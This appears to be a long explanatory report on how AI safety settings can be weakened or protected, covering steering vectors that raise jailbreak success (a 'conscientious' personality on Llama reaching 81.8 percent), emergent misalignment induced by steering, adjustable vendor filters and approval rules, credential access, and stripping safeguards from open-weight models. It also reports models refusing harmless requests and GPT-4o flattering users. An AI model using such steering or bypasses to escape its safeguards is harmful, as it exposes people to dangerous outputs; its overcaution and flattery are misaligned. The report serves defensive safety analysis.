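On Llama 3.1 8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest when the researchers described it in the system prompt, with an attack success rate of 3.8 percent. When they used steering to create the same personality, the rate was 81.8 percent, the highest of all 25 personalities. The model expressed the personality about equally strongly under both methods on harmless prompts, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference. In this model, the vector for conscientiousness pointed further against refusal than any other trait's vector. A user who moved a slider towards "responsible and kind" could make the model much more dangerous without noticeably changing how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

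Steering had little effect on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B, whichever personality was used. The researchers suggest that these models' safety mechanisms resist this kind of steering. The same coefficient may instead have had a weaker effect in these models, because activations are larger in some models than in others and the researchers matched the strengths only on Llama.

*PERSONA* (2026) found a similar mismatch between labels and risks. The model's safety training blocked steering towards "self-interested", but steering towards "careless" and "inventive" got past its safety constraints, even though a slider labelled "inventive" would look harmless in almost any writing app. The paper recommends that developers exclude or restrict such traits.

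A system prompt can also increase the effect of steering. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model prompted to play an evil character complied with none of the most harmful requests without steering. With the default assistant character and a particular steering coefficient, it complied with 45 percent. With the evil character and the same coefficient, it complied with 95 percent. Testing the prompt and the coefficient separately would have badly underestimated the risk of combining them.

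### Steering that makes a model broadly harmful

Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer trains a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the model starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could have the same effect. They trained a copy of a model on insecure code, then gave the copy and the original the same 6,000 programming prompts. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as a steering vector, which they added to the original model.

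They repeated this with six models and measured the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful and coherent answer. For Qwen3.5 27B on StrongREJECT, this share was 0 percent for the original model, 20 percent for the copy trained on insecure code and 23 percent for the steered original. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 2, 22 and 58 percent.

The harm didn't grow steadily with the coefficient. In a separate series of tests on Qwen3.5 27B, the results were:

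| Coefficient | Harmful and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

At a coefficient of 5 the model was incoherent, and only four of its 313 answers made enough sense to count. A developer who tested only 1 and 5 would conclude that the control was safe. The worst setting that a slider permits may therefore lie in the middle of its range.

Vectors from copies trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The danger therefore depends heavily on where a vector comes from, which a user may not know. Cao and colleagues note that developers could store vectors in a database and reuse them for different requests. An operator who took a vector for "coding style" from such a database couldn't tell from the label whether its maker had used insecure code.

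### Removing the safety cost

Ideally, a developer would keep the useful part of a vector and discard the part that weakens safety. After the March audit showed that removing the known refusal direction wasn't enough, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, developed software that searches for a different direction to remove. It is designed to keep refusals of harmful requests at least as likely as in the unsteered model. The steered trait must stay close to its original strength, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase.

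They tested vectors for three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. The tests covered plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they hadn't used in the search. Average attack success at a coefficient of 1 was:

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
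| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Newly found direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors produced 88 to 113 percent of the intended effect, depending on the model. At coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, none raised attack success more than 5 points above the unsteered model's rate. Compared with the original vectors, they increased refusals of borderline but harmless requests by up to about 4 points.

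For one vector on Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Kasneci dropped both limits on the search. Attack success fell only about 2 points further than it had with the limits, while false refusals rose 50 points above the unsteered model's rate. Users would have good reason to turn off a correction that causes so many false refusals.

Flipping the sign of the original vectors doesn't always reverse their effect on safety. Mainly positive coefficients weakened safety in the two Qwen models, but both signs could weaken it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the success rate of one automated attack rose by 30 points at a coefficient of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5. If an operator had limited a slider to negative coefficients based on tests of Qwen, the slider could still have weakened safety in Llama.

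Given these results, a developer could plausibly offer a fixed set of corrected vectors. Correcting vectors that users create themselves would be harder, because someone would have to run the search and the safety tests for each one.

### Steering as a defence

An operator can also use steering to protect a model from a harmful system prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, using malicious prompts that told the models to hide their own mistakes or to dismiss people in distress. Steering towards honesty or compassion largely restored the intended behaviour.

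The simplest version, which added the same vector to every token, lowered scores on all three capability tests even at the best coefficient the researchers found. It also made the model repeat itself more in long conversations.

The researchers therefore designed two selective versions. Both measure how far each token's activations point in the honest direction and change only the tokens below a boundary. One version moves them all to the same target value. The other reflects them across the boundary, so the tokens furthest below it move the most. With a boundary at 2, for example, this version would move a token at −1 to 5 and a token at 1.5 to 2.5, and would leave a token at 3 unchanged.

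The mirror version preserved capability best. The target version did nearly as well, but lost capability when the researchers steered Llama towards honesty. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the target version raised Llama's score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent, and the mirror version raised it to 75.5 percent. The same vector raised the MASK score of a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, from 46.2 percent to 79.4 percent with the target version and 74.6 percent with the mirror version.

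This defence makes most sense when the operator controls the steering and the customer controls only the system prompt. A customer who wrote a malicious prompt then couldn't remove the steering meant to correct for it. But Herbster and colleagues leave tests on refusals for future work, so their results don't show whether the defence would stop a model from helping with weapons or fraud. The defence also requires access to the model's activations, and a user with that access could switch it off.

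### Sliders for tone and personality

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbot designs with 14 people. In one, users controlled the steering with a slider from −100 to 100, for example from budget to luxury when asking for a restaurant. In another, the software inferred the coefficient from the user's replies. Users could change that coefficient just by complaining about the answers, which makes it less clear who controls the setting.

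The researchers chose everyday planning because it is low-risk. Their computer experiments examined whether steering changed the model's expressed preferences and whether it worked alongside written requests. They don't show whether moving a slider towards luxury also changes refusals, and the JSON experiment is a reason not to rule that out.

Other sliders look the same but don't use steering. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) gave 60 participants a chatbot with eight personality sliders, whose values the software wrote into the prompt with every message. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) describes a box of physical sliders for an AI character, where GPT-4o rewrites each reply to match the chosen personality. These designs need different safety tests. A slider that changes the prompt may have the opposite effect on safety from one that uses steering, as the conscientious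 personality did on Llama. When a slider controls how replies are rewritten, the rewriting happens after the first model has answered or refused, so the tests have to cover the rewriting model as well.

One safety benchmark isn't enough to test a slider that uses steering. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique meant to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait, which adds vectors during training and removes them afterwards. When they raised the flattery vector's coefficient from 0 to 3 on Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it started, at 48 percent. The score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 67 to 61 percent, while compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have reported no change, an improvement or a decline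 in safety, depending on the test. Each result came from a single run, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

A developer should therefore run several refusal tests on the exact model and vector, using both plain requests and attacks, at settings across the whole slider. The developer should also count refusals of harmless requests and check for changes in capability and prejudice. If users or operators can also write a system prompt, the developer has to test harmful prompts and slider settings together.

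Sliders are harder to test in combination because their effects can add up. Suppose a "friendly" slider and an "inventive" slider each move the model 1.5 units away from refusal. In the earlier example, the harmful request started at 2, so either slider alone would leave it at 0.5 and the model would refuse. Together they would take it to −1, and the model would answer. Eight sliders with five positions each have 390,625 combinations, far too many for a full set of safety tests. The developer could use overlap with the refusal direction to pick the most suspicious combinations, but the March audit suggests that this would miss some dangerous ones.

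A tone slider can weaken a safeguard, even though it isn't one itself. A safety case that relies on the model's refusals can count only those that remain at the worst combination of settings a malicious user could choose. One practical answer is to offer fewer choices. The designers of the physical sliders are working on a version with a small set of ready-made personalities, because people find it hard to adjust abstract traits one by one. A developer could test every personality in such a set before release.

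## What do AI services let users change, and what do they lock?

Most commercial AI services let customers change a few safety settings and lock some other protections. Otherwise, they differ widely. Google leaves the adjustable filters for its newer Gemini models off by default, while Microsoft requires customers to apply for permission to turn similar filters off.

### Why make safety adjustable?

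A single safety standard has to suit everyone who uses a model, but people disagree about what is acceptable. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of alcohol, which is legal for adults in most Western countries but strictly prohibited in many other countries. A publisher serving Arab and Islamic countries may want a model that leaves alcohol out of its stories, but few Western customers would want that as a default.

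A fixed standard also gets in the way of legitimate work. Game developers need violent dialogue, and harassment trainers have to recognise discriminatory remarks. In one of the researchers' tests, a public prosecutor asks why all the targets in a case might be male college students of colour. The system prompt permitted discussion of bias in how offenders choose victims, but Llama 3.1 8B refused on the grounds that the answer could help someone discriminate.

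A developer could train a separate model for each group, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this would be too expensive. Giving an existing filter a new policy may not work either. Piao (2026) notes that image-safety filters trained on a fixed list of harms perform poorly on policies they weren't trained on.

These arguments are most convincing when the people who choose the setting also live with the results, as when a publisher bans alcohol from its own stories. But a customer who loosens a filter to make intimate images of a real person harms someone who had no say in the choice. Differences in social norms don't justify that, so adjustable safety needs limits on what customers can change.

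### The settings at four companies

Cohere's *Safety Modes* covers the language models that the Canadian company sells to businesses. Google's *Safety settings* covers Gemini, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* covers the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [flex]* covers one version of the FLUX image generator. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot Chat, has a separate switch.

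| Setting | Range | Default | Holder | Locked minimum | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere: safety mode, newer models | Strict or contextual | Contextual | Programmer | Core harms, such as content that endangers children | None, but "off" is unavailable |
| Google: Gemini filters | Off, or block few, some or most | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Programmer | Core harms, such as content that endangers children | None |
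| Microsoft: Azure filters | Block from low, medium or high severity | Medium | Business customer | High-severity content, unless Microsoft approves a change | To turn a filter partly or fully off |
| Microsoft: Copilot Chat protection | On or off for each conversation | On | Employee | Defences against prompt injection, plus copyright and image protections | From the employer's administrator |
| Black Forest Labs: safety tolerance | 0 to 5 | 2 | Programmer | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | To go beyond 5 |

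These services combine four designs: letting users choose any value, including off; limiting users to a range that excludes the loosest values; locking a minimum; and requiring approval before users can loosen a setting further.

### Free choice

Google lets any programmer turn off Gemini's adjustable filters. In recent models they are off by default, because Google considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. Changing the default can therefore only add protection. People using an app built on one of these models benefit from the filters only if the app's programmer turned them on.

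Google's guide for business customers, *Safety and content filters*, could easily mislead programmers about the default filter setting. It gives "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but an example further down still marks "block medium and above" as the default. A programmer who relied on the example and left the setting alone would have no filter. Setting the value explicitly is safer.

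The same threshold can also block different content in different Google products. The standard Gemini service blocks content according to the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second describes something worse. By default, the business version uses both probability and severity for API requests, but the settings in its web console use probability alone. An operator who tested a threshold in the console and then used the API would get a different filter from the one they tested.

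Turning off automatic blocking can be reasonable, for example when an operator has its own moderation system and wants only Google's risk scores. Google's guide for app builders, *Understand and configure safety settings*, recommends the "block none" setting for this purpose because it returns the scores without blocking anything. In the business version, however, Google restricts "block none" to some customers, while anyone can choose "off", which returns no scores. Operators without access to "block none" must either let Google block content or go without the scores.

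App builders write these settings into the app's code. If that code runs on a phone, a technically skilled user may be able to change it and gain control of the settings without the operator intending it. A threat model should therefore cover where the software enforces a setting as well as who holds the account.

### Bounded ranges

Cohere used to let customers turn its safety modes off. It removed that option with Command R7B, a small model released in late 2024, leaving only the strict and contextual modes.

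Each mode adds a short instruction to the prompt, much as Mistral's optional flag did. Both instructions tell the model to reject requests for child sexual abuse material. The strict one also tells it to reject any content related to violence, hate, misinformation or sex, to avoid profanity, and to give no instructions for illegal or regulated activities. The contextual one permits information and creative writing on sensitive subjects, as long as the answer couldn't directly or indirectly lead to harm.

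Cohere illustrates the difference between its contextual and strict modes with a request to explain "in gory detail" how people died of the plague. The model explains the disease in contextual mode but refuses in strict mode because the details might cause distress. A history teacher would have good reason to avoid strict mode, but Cohere doesn't publish how often either mode refuses harmless requests or prevents harmful answers.

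An operator that selects strict mode may not get it. When a programmer connects the model to tools or gives it documents, Cohere's software switches to contextual mode, whatever mode the programmer chose. A school that tested a strict chatbot and later connected it to a library of textbooks would lose the strict instruction without changing its safety setting. Cohere also warns that it hasn't optimised the modes for its reasoning model when reasoning is on.

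The range of Black Forest Labs' safety setting depends on the model. Black Forest Labs' *Edit or create an image with Flux1 Kontext [max]* gives an older model's range as 0 to 6, whereas the FLUX.2 range stops at 5. The company doesn't define the harm allowed at each number, so a 5 on one model may not match a 5 on another. Replicate, a platform that hosts other companies' models, offers values up to 6 on one FLUX model when the customer only types a description, but caps the setting at 2 when the customer supplies an image. The cap makes sense because an uploaded photograph may show a real person.

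### Locked minimums

All four companies keep some protection that ordinary customers can't remove. Black Forest Labs locks the filters for the harms that an adjustable setting would handle worst. According to the company's description of FLUX.1 Kontext, as hosted by NVIDIA, customers can't adjust or remove the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the hosted service, but they can adjust filters for other content, such as gore. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* makes a similar division for the newer models.

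If the filters work as described, a customer who moves the slider to 5 should therefore see more gore but no more intimate images of real people. The protection of the people shown then depends on how many of these images the fixed filters catch, not on the customer's setting. Black Forest Labs hasn't published that figure for the filters alone.

Locking a filter stops customers from loosening it, but they can still send as many requests as they like. Black Forest Labs doesn't charge for blocked requests, which is fair to customers whose harmless pictures trigger the filter but also makes failed attempts free for malicious customers. The company monitors use and may ban customers who repeatedly and intentionally break its rules, so it has to rely on bans rather than price to deter them.

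Companies can also be vague about what they have locked. Google's guide for app builders lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Gemini's built-in protections cover. Its guide for business customers lists only child sexual abuse material and certain personal information as covered by fixed filters. Both guides may be accurate, since some of the built-in protection could come from training the model to refuse. But fixed filters and trained refusals can fail in different ways, so anyone writing a safety case would need to specify which one covers dangerous weapons.

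### Approval before loosening

Azure's filters rate violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default, they block content rated medium or high. Any customer can change this to block only high-severity content, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval.

The approval rule doesn't cover every protection. Any Azure customer can turn off the separate detector for jailbreak attempts, which is on by default. The detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default, so an operator could keep the violence filter at its strictest level and still have no dedicated protection against those instructions.

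Confusing labels could lead operators to choose the wrong level. According to Microsoft's overview of its newer controls, "low" flags content of low severity and above and is the least restrictive level, while "high" flags only the most severe content and is the most restrictive. If the descriptions of what each level flags are right, the restrictiveness labels are reversed. Microsoft's older guide correctly describes blocking content from low severity upwards as the strictest configuration. A school that trusted the newer labels and chose "high" would get the weakest filter available without approval.

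In Azure, an agent's own set of controls completely overrides the set on the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter, but the agent has no control for violence in its tool calls, so Azure doesn't check those calls for violence. Test results for the model therefore don't automatically apply to an agent built on it.

In Copilot Chat, an employee can turn off harmful content protection for one conversation if an administrator has made the switch available. Microsoft suggests this option for people in content moderation, investigations, law enforcement and legal review. The protection comes back on in the next conversation, so a moderator can't leave it off for months by forgetting to restore it. But the employee can't turn it back on within the same conversation, even after moving to a topic that doesn't require it to be off.

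Approval to turn off content filters also doesn't help when the model itself refuses a request. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, reported refusals of requests about booking medical appointments and running a job portal. The filters for violence and self-harm were already at the loosest level available without approval. The wording of the refusals suggests that they came from the model.

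### How Controllable Safety Alignment works

Zhang and colleagues wanted to give organisations more precise control than a slider allows. Their method trains one model to follow many safety configurations, which are plain-language descriptions of what the model may and may not produce. One configuration, for a game studio, allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs, a distinction that a slider for violence couldn't express.

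An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the studio, writes the configuration. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and places the approved version at the start of the system prompt. The studio then gets its own connection to the adapted model. Its employees and players can send messages but can't edit the configuration.

The researchers made it a condition of using the method that the controllable model is "never directly exposed to the end users", because a malicious user could write a configuration that permits harm. A model that follows configurations more closely would be more useful to such a user, as xAI later found with Grok 4.20 and harmful system prompts.

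To train the model, the researchers did the following:

1. They collected 39,699 prompts from two public sets of safe and risky requests and sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations.
2. They wrote configurations that allowed some categories and forbade others. Eight categories give 256 combinations, and ten ways of wording each one give 2,560 possible configurations.
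3. They paired each prompt with four kinds of configuration, so that the same request was acceptable under some and unacceptable under others.
4. They generated several answers with GPT-4o and with a copy of GPT-4o whose safety training they had removed. Another AI model identified the risks in each answer and checked whether it addressed the request.
5. They gave each answer an error score. A forbidden risk added a large penalty, failing to address the request added a medium one, and a permitted risk added a small one.
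6. They trained the model to imitate good answers, then to prefer them to worse ones. The second stage is called direct preference optimisation.

Suppose the small, medium and large penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3. If the configuration permits violence, a useful but violent scene gets a penalty of 0.1 and a refusal gets 1, so the model learns to write the scene. If the configuration forbids violence, the scene's penalty is 3, so the model learns to refuse. The small penalty for permitted risks discourages the model from adding violence to a story that doesn't need it.

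### Scores and results

The researchers combine helpfulness and safety in one score:

score = average of (helpfulness × safety)

Helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the answer complies with the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so it adds nothing to the score. The published formula averages over configurations but only adds up the prompt scores within each one. With 40 prompts per configuration, scores could reach 40. The reported scores are all below 1, so the researchers must also have averaged over prompts.

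This score allows good answers to compensate for bad ones. Suppose a model receives ten requests and gives six helpful and safe answers, one helpful but unsafe answer and three refusals. Its score is (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. A second model that gives five helpful and safe answers and five refusals also scores 0.5. A game studio might be equally happy with either, but someone worried about weapons would strongly prefer the second.

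The main test used 3,200 prompts and eight configurations, three of which involved categories left out of training: weapons, drugs and sexual content. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score | Helpful but unsafe, new categories | Score, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.182 | 2.9% | 0.091 |
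| Configuration and five examples | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.217 | 3.0% | 0.141 |
| First training stage only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.238 | 15.8% | 0.189 |
| Both training stages | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.408 | 8.0% | 0.293 |
| Both stages, and the model checks its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.368 | 4.0% | 0.274 |

Training more than doubled the share of answers that were both helpful and safe, but it also raised the share of unsafe ones. The effect was larger for GPT-4o, on which the researchers could run only the first stage. In the familiar categories, its unsafe answers rose from 0.8 to 13.3 percent, yet its score improved from 0.264 to 0.361. Reporting only the score in a safety case would make this change look like progress.

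The fully trained Llama model averaged 98.72 percent on standard tests of general safety, compared with 98.69 percent before, so the method didn't make it broadly unsafe. The extra failures came when the model had to tell permitted content from forbidden content.

People also judged the answers to 200 prompts written for five realistic organisations. The trained model's answers were both helpful and safe 77 percent of the time and unsafe 8 percent of the time. For the best practical alternative, the figures were 64 and 19 percent. The trained model had particular trouble with requests that mixed permitted and forbidden material, such as a request for a scene with both a duel and sex when a studio's rules allowed only the duel.

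Training a model to rank instructions doesn't produce this skill by itself. The researchers believe that OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini on an instruction hierarchy, but adding the configuration to its prompt lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.251. They think the two kinds of training complement each other, because a hierarchy could help stop end users from using their messages to override the configuration.

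A written configuration is harder to test than a slider. Black Forest Labs could test all six whole-number values of its safety tolerance, but no developer can test every paragraph a customer might write, or measure the worst permitted configuration in advance. The provider would have to test each approved version and retest it after every edit.

### Access tied to credentials

A model can't verify a user's claim to be a nurse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", including their intent and any safeguards outside the model. With credential-based access, the provider has a person or system verify something about the applicant, such as their identity, employer or profession, and links the looser setting to their account.

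Controllable Safety Alignment, a research proposal, allows only authorised experts to submit a configuration. Its main text does not specify how a provider would verify them. Copilot Chat relies on the employer, who already knows which employees investigate crimes or moderate content.

In company accounts, OpenAI lets administrators control access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. The model is off by default and starts with a two-week preview for administrators, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Administrators can turn it on for approved research users and decide who will have access after the preview. A malicious employee would have to get past both the approval process and the administrator, but an administrator who enabled everyone on the approved list would add little protection.

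Credential checks will approve some malicious applicants and reject some honest ones. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for access, ten of them malicious, and that the check rejects nine of those ten and a fifth of the honest applicants. The provider then approves 792 honest people and one malicious one, and turns away 198 honest people, or 22 for every malicious applicant it stops. One malicious customer among 793 is a minor problem if approval unlocks violent game dialogue, but may be too many if it unlocks help with a biological weapon.

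Some of the people who pass the check will have forged their credentials, and a biologist with a real university post can still want to cause harm. The check reduces the number of malicious users and makes those who remain easier to identify afterwards.

Stolen accounts could be a bigger problem than false applications. If criminals took over 1 percent of the 793 approved accounts in a year, they would control about eight, compared with the one account the provider approved by mistake. An approved account is also a more attractive target than an ordinary one because it can do more. Repeated password checks would help, as they would with parental controls. So would a setting that expires, as Copilot Chat's does at the end of each conversation.

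Monitoring could reveal a stolen account, for example if a dermatology clinic's account began asking about explosives. But Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to change its abuse monitoring as well as its filters. If a customer has both turned off, the filters no longer block a thief's requests, and Microsoft loses its best chance of noticing the theft. Microsoft may set stricter conditions for turning off monitoring on some advanced models, which is a sensible precaution.

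These checks can also obstruct legitimate users. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a startup whose work involves sensitive material. The startup had loosened Azure's filters as far as it could without approval, but they still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the startup had removed anything that could be misread. It applied to modify the filters, and Microsoft refused because the startup was "Unmanaged", meaning that it wasn't a customer managed by a Microsoft account team. Microsoft added that it wasn't accepting applications for managed status.

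This is one customer's account, but Microsoft's terms support the main point. Only customers and partners with an account team, or those in an eligible programme, can apply. The rule has some safety value because a company with an account team is easier to identify and hold responsible. But eligibility depends largely on the applicant's commercial relationship with Microsoft, and a small charity that helps abuse survivors may need the change more than a large retailer does. Approving a narrow exception, such as descriptions of abuse in support conversations, would carry less risk than turning off a whole filter, and plain-language configurations would suit such exceptions well.

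### Published rules on who may change a default

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules for how their models should respond when customers ask for different behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. The company's March 2026 explanation describes three groups:

- Hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override. They are mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority.
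- User-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, which change only when someone gives an explicit instruction.
- Guideline-level defaults, such as tone and style, which the model may also adjust from context.

OpenAI lets users override its default against abuse, for example by asking to be insulted for fun, but not its hard rule against helping someone make a bomb. Users under 18 get additional safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps the hard rules few because rules that nobody can change may limit intellectual freedom.

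Requiring an explicit instruction is useful for safety even though anyone can give one. It prevents a model from gradually becoming less truthful because a user seems to enjoy agreement. It also leaves a record of who asked for the change. The requirement mainly protects people who don't want false information, since those who do can still request it.

In these documents, "cannot override" is a weaker guarantee than it is for a slider. Black Forest Labs' software can reject a safety tolerance of 6 whatever the customer writes, but OpenAI's hard rules, like any instruction hierarchy, depend on training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that it usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead. Because the rules show only what OpenAI intends, a safety case also needs test results to show how the model behaves.

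The rules also change over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records an update in August 2026 that clarified the principles for teenagers. According to Releasebot, another update on 29 October adjusted some behavioural defaults and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. A safety case that relies on a default should name the version of the rules it used, since a later version may change the default or who can override it.

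Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement. Operators can change Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and end users can change them further within the operators' limits. The Decoder reports that rigid rules now apply only to "hard constraints", or absolute prohibitions. For everything else, Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons behind its principles so that it can apply them in unfamiliar situations.

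Claude's judgement could help with cases that a fixed list handles badly. An operator such as a medical charity might reasonably permit frank discussion of overdoses, and Claude could take that into account while still responding carefully to a user who seems to be in danger. But the same instruction may produce different behaviour in different conversations, so testing this judgement requires many realistic conversations, including some in which the operator or the user lies about the reason for the request.

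## What is left when the user runs the model?

Locked settings and approval rules work because the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) controls its system prompt, temperature, guidance strength, filters and any steering, and can train it further. Black Forest Labs can reject a safety tolerance of 6 on its hosted service, but it never sees the requests that people send to copies on their own computers.

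The developer also can no longer correct mistakes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

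Most users don't know how to retrain a model, but that offers little protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. The worst permitted setting of an open-weight model is therefore the most harmful version that anyone builds and shares.

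Size is more of an obstacle. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will use such a model through a hosting company, which then controls the settings. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

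A developer could publish only part of a model and keep the rest on its own server, or encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense. The encryption methods are also limited to models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model.

### Stable Diffusion's image filter

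Stable Diffusion's code came with a safety checker, a program that examined each finished image and withheld those it classified as inappropriate. Anyone who ran the code could leave the checker out. Schramowski and colleagues, who developed Safe Latent Diffusion, tested the image generator that lexica.art had recently added, using examples they knew the checker would withhold. The site produced the images, apparently without any restrictions.

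They took this as a sign that some people wanted to deactivate the filter. Because they tested the site from outside, they couldn't tell whether its operator had removed the filter or replaced it with a weaker one. Either way, the operator made the choice, and visitors who would have liked the original filter didn't get it.

The checker didn't stop deliberate misuse either. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who installed the standard software and left the checker on still had its protection, but a test of one website can't show how many people did this.

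### Removing dangerous material from training data

No prompt or setting can bring out knowledge that a model never acquired. Further training can still add it, so researchers measure how much training a protection withstands, often in steps. In each step, the software runs a small batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights once.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some. Their strongest filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the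 researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

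Even so, the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. An attacker could easily afford much more computing than was tested. Finding suitable text might be harder than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage. They argue that a person who can search for the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker if the passage is hard for a novice to understand.

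Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, that model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. To restore the medical ability, an attacker had to train the token-filtered model on 13 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

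In their tests, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest model was less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Filtering out only part of the training text on a dangerous subject may not make a model any less capable in that subject. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This is unsurprising, because a fact that appears in 100 papers will probably still appear in about 50 after such a cut. A developer whose safety case relies on filtering therefore has to state what it removed and what the model can still do.

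Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can provide lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simpler tendency such as toxicity. The small effect of filtering sexual images out of Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data fits that pattern.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case than biology, because people need much the same skills to repair a software flaw as to exploit it. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, ahead of its open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

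| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

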